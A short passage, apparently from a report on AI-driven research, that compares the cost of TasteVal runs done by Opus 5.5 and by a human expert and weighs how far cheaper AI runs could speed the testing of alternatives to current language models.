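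AI could still shorten the search without having an original idea, by testing the alternatives to today's language models that researchers have already proposed. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so a company could pay for about 32 AI runs for the price of one human run. The extra runs would help a great deal if small experiments can reveal which method is best, but much less if a method's advantages appear only in very large training runs.
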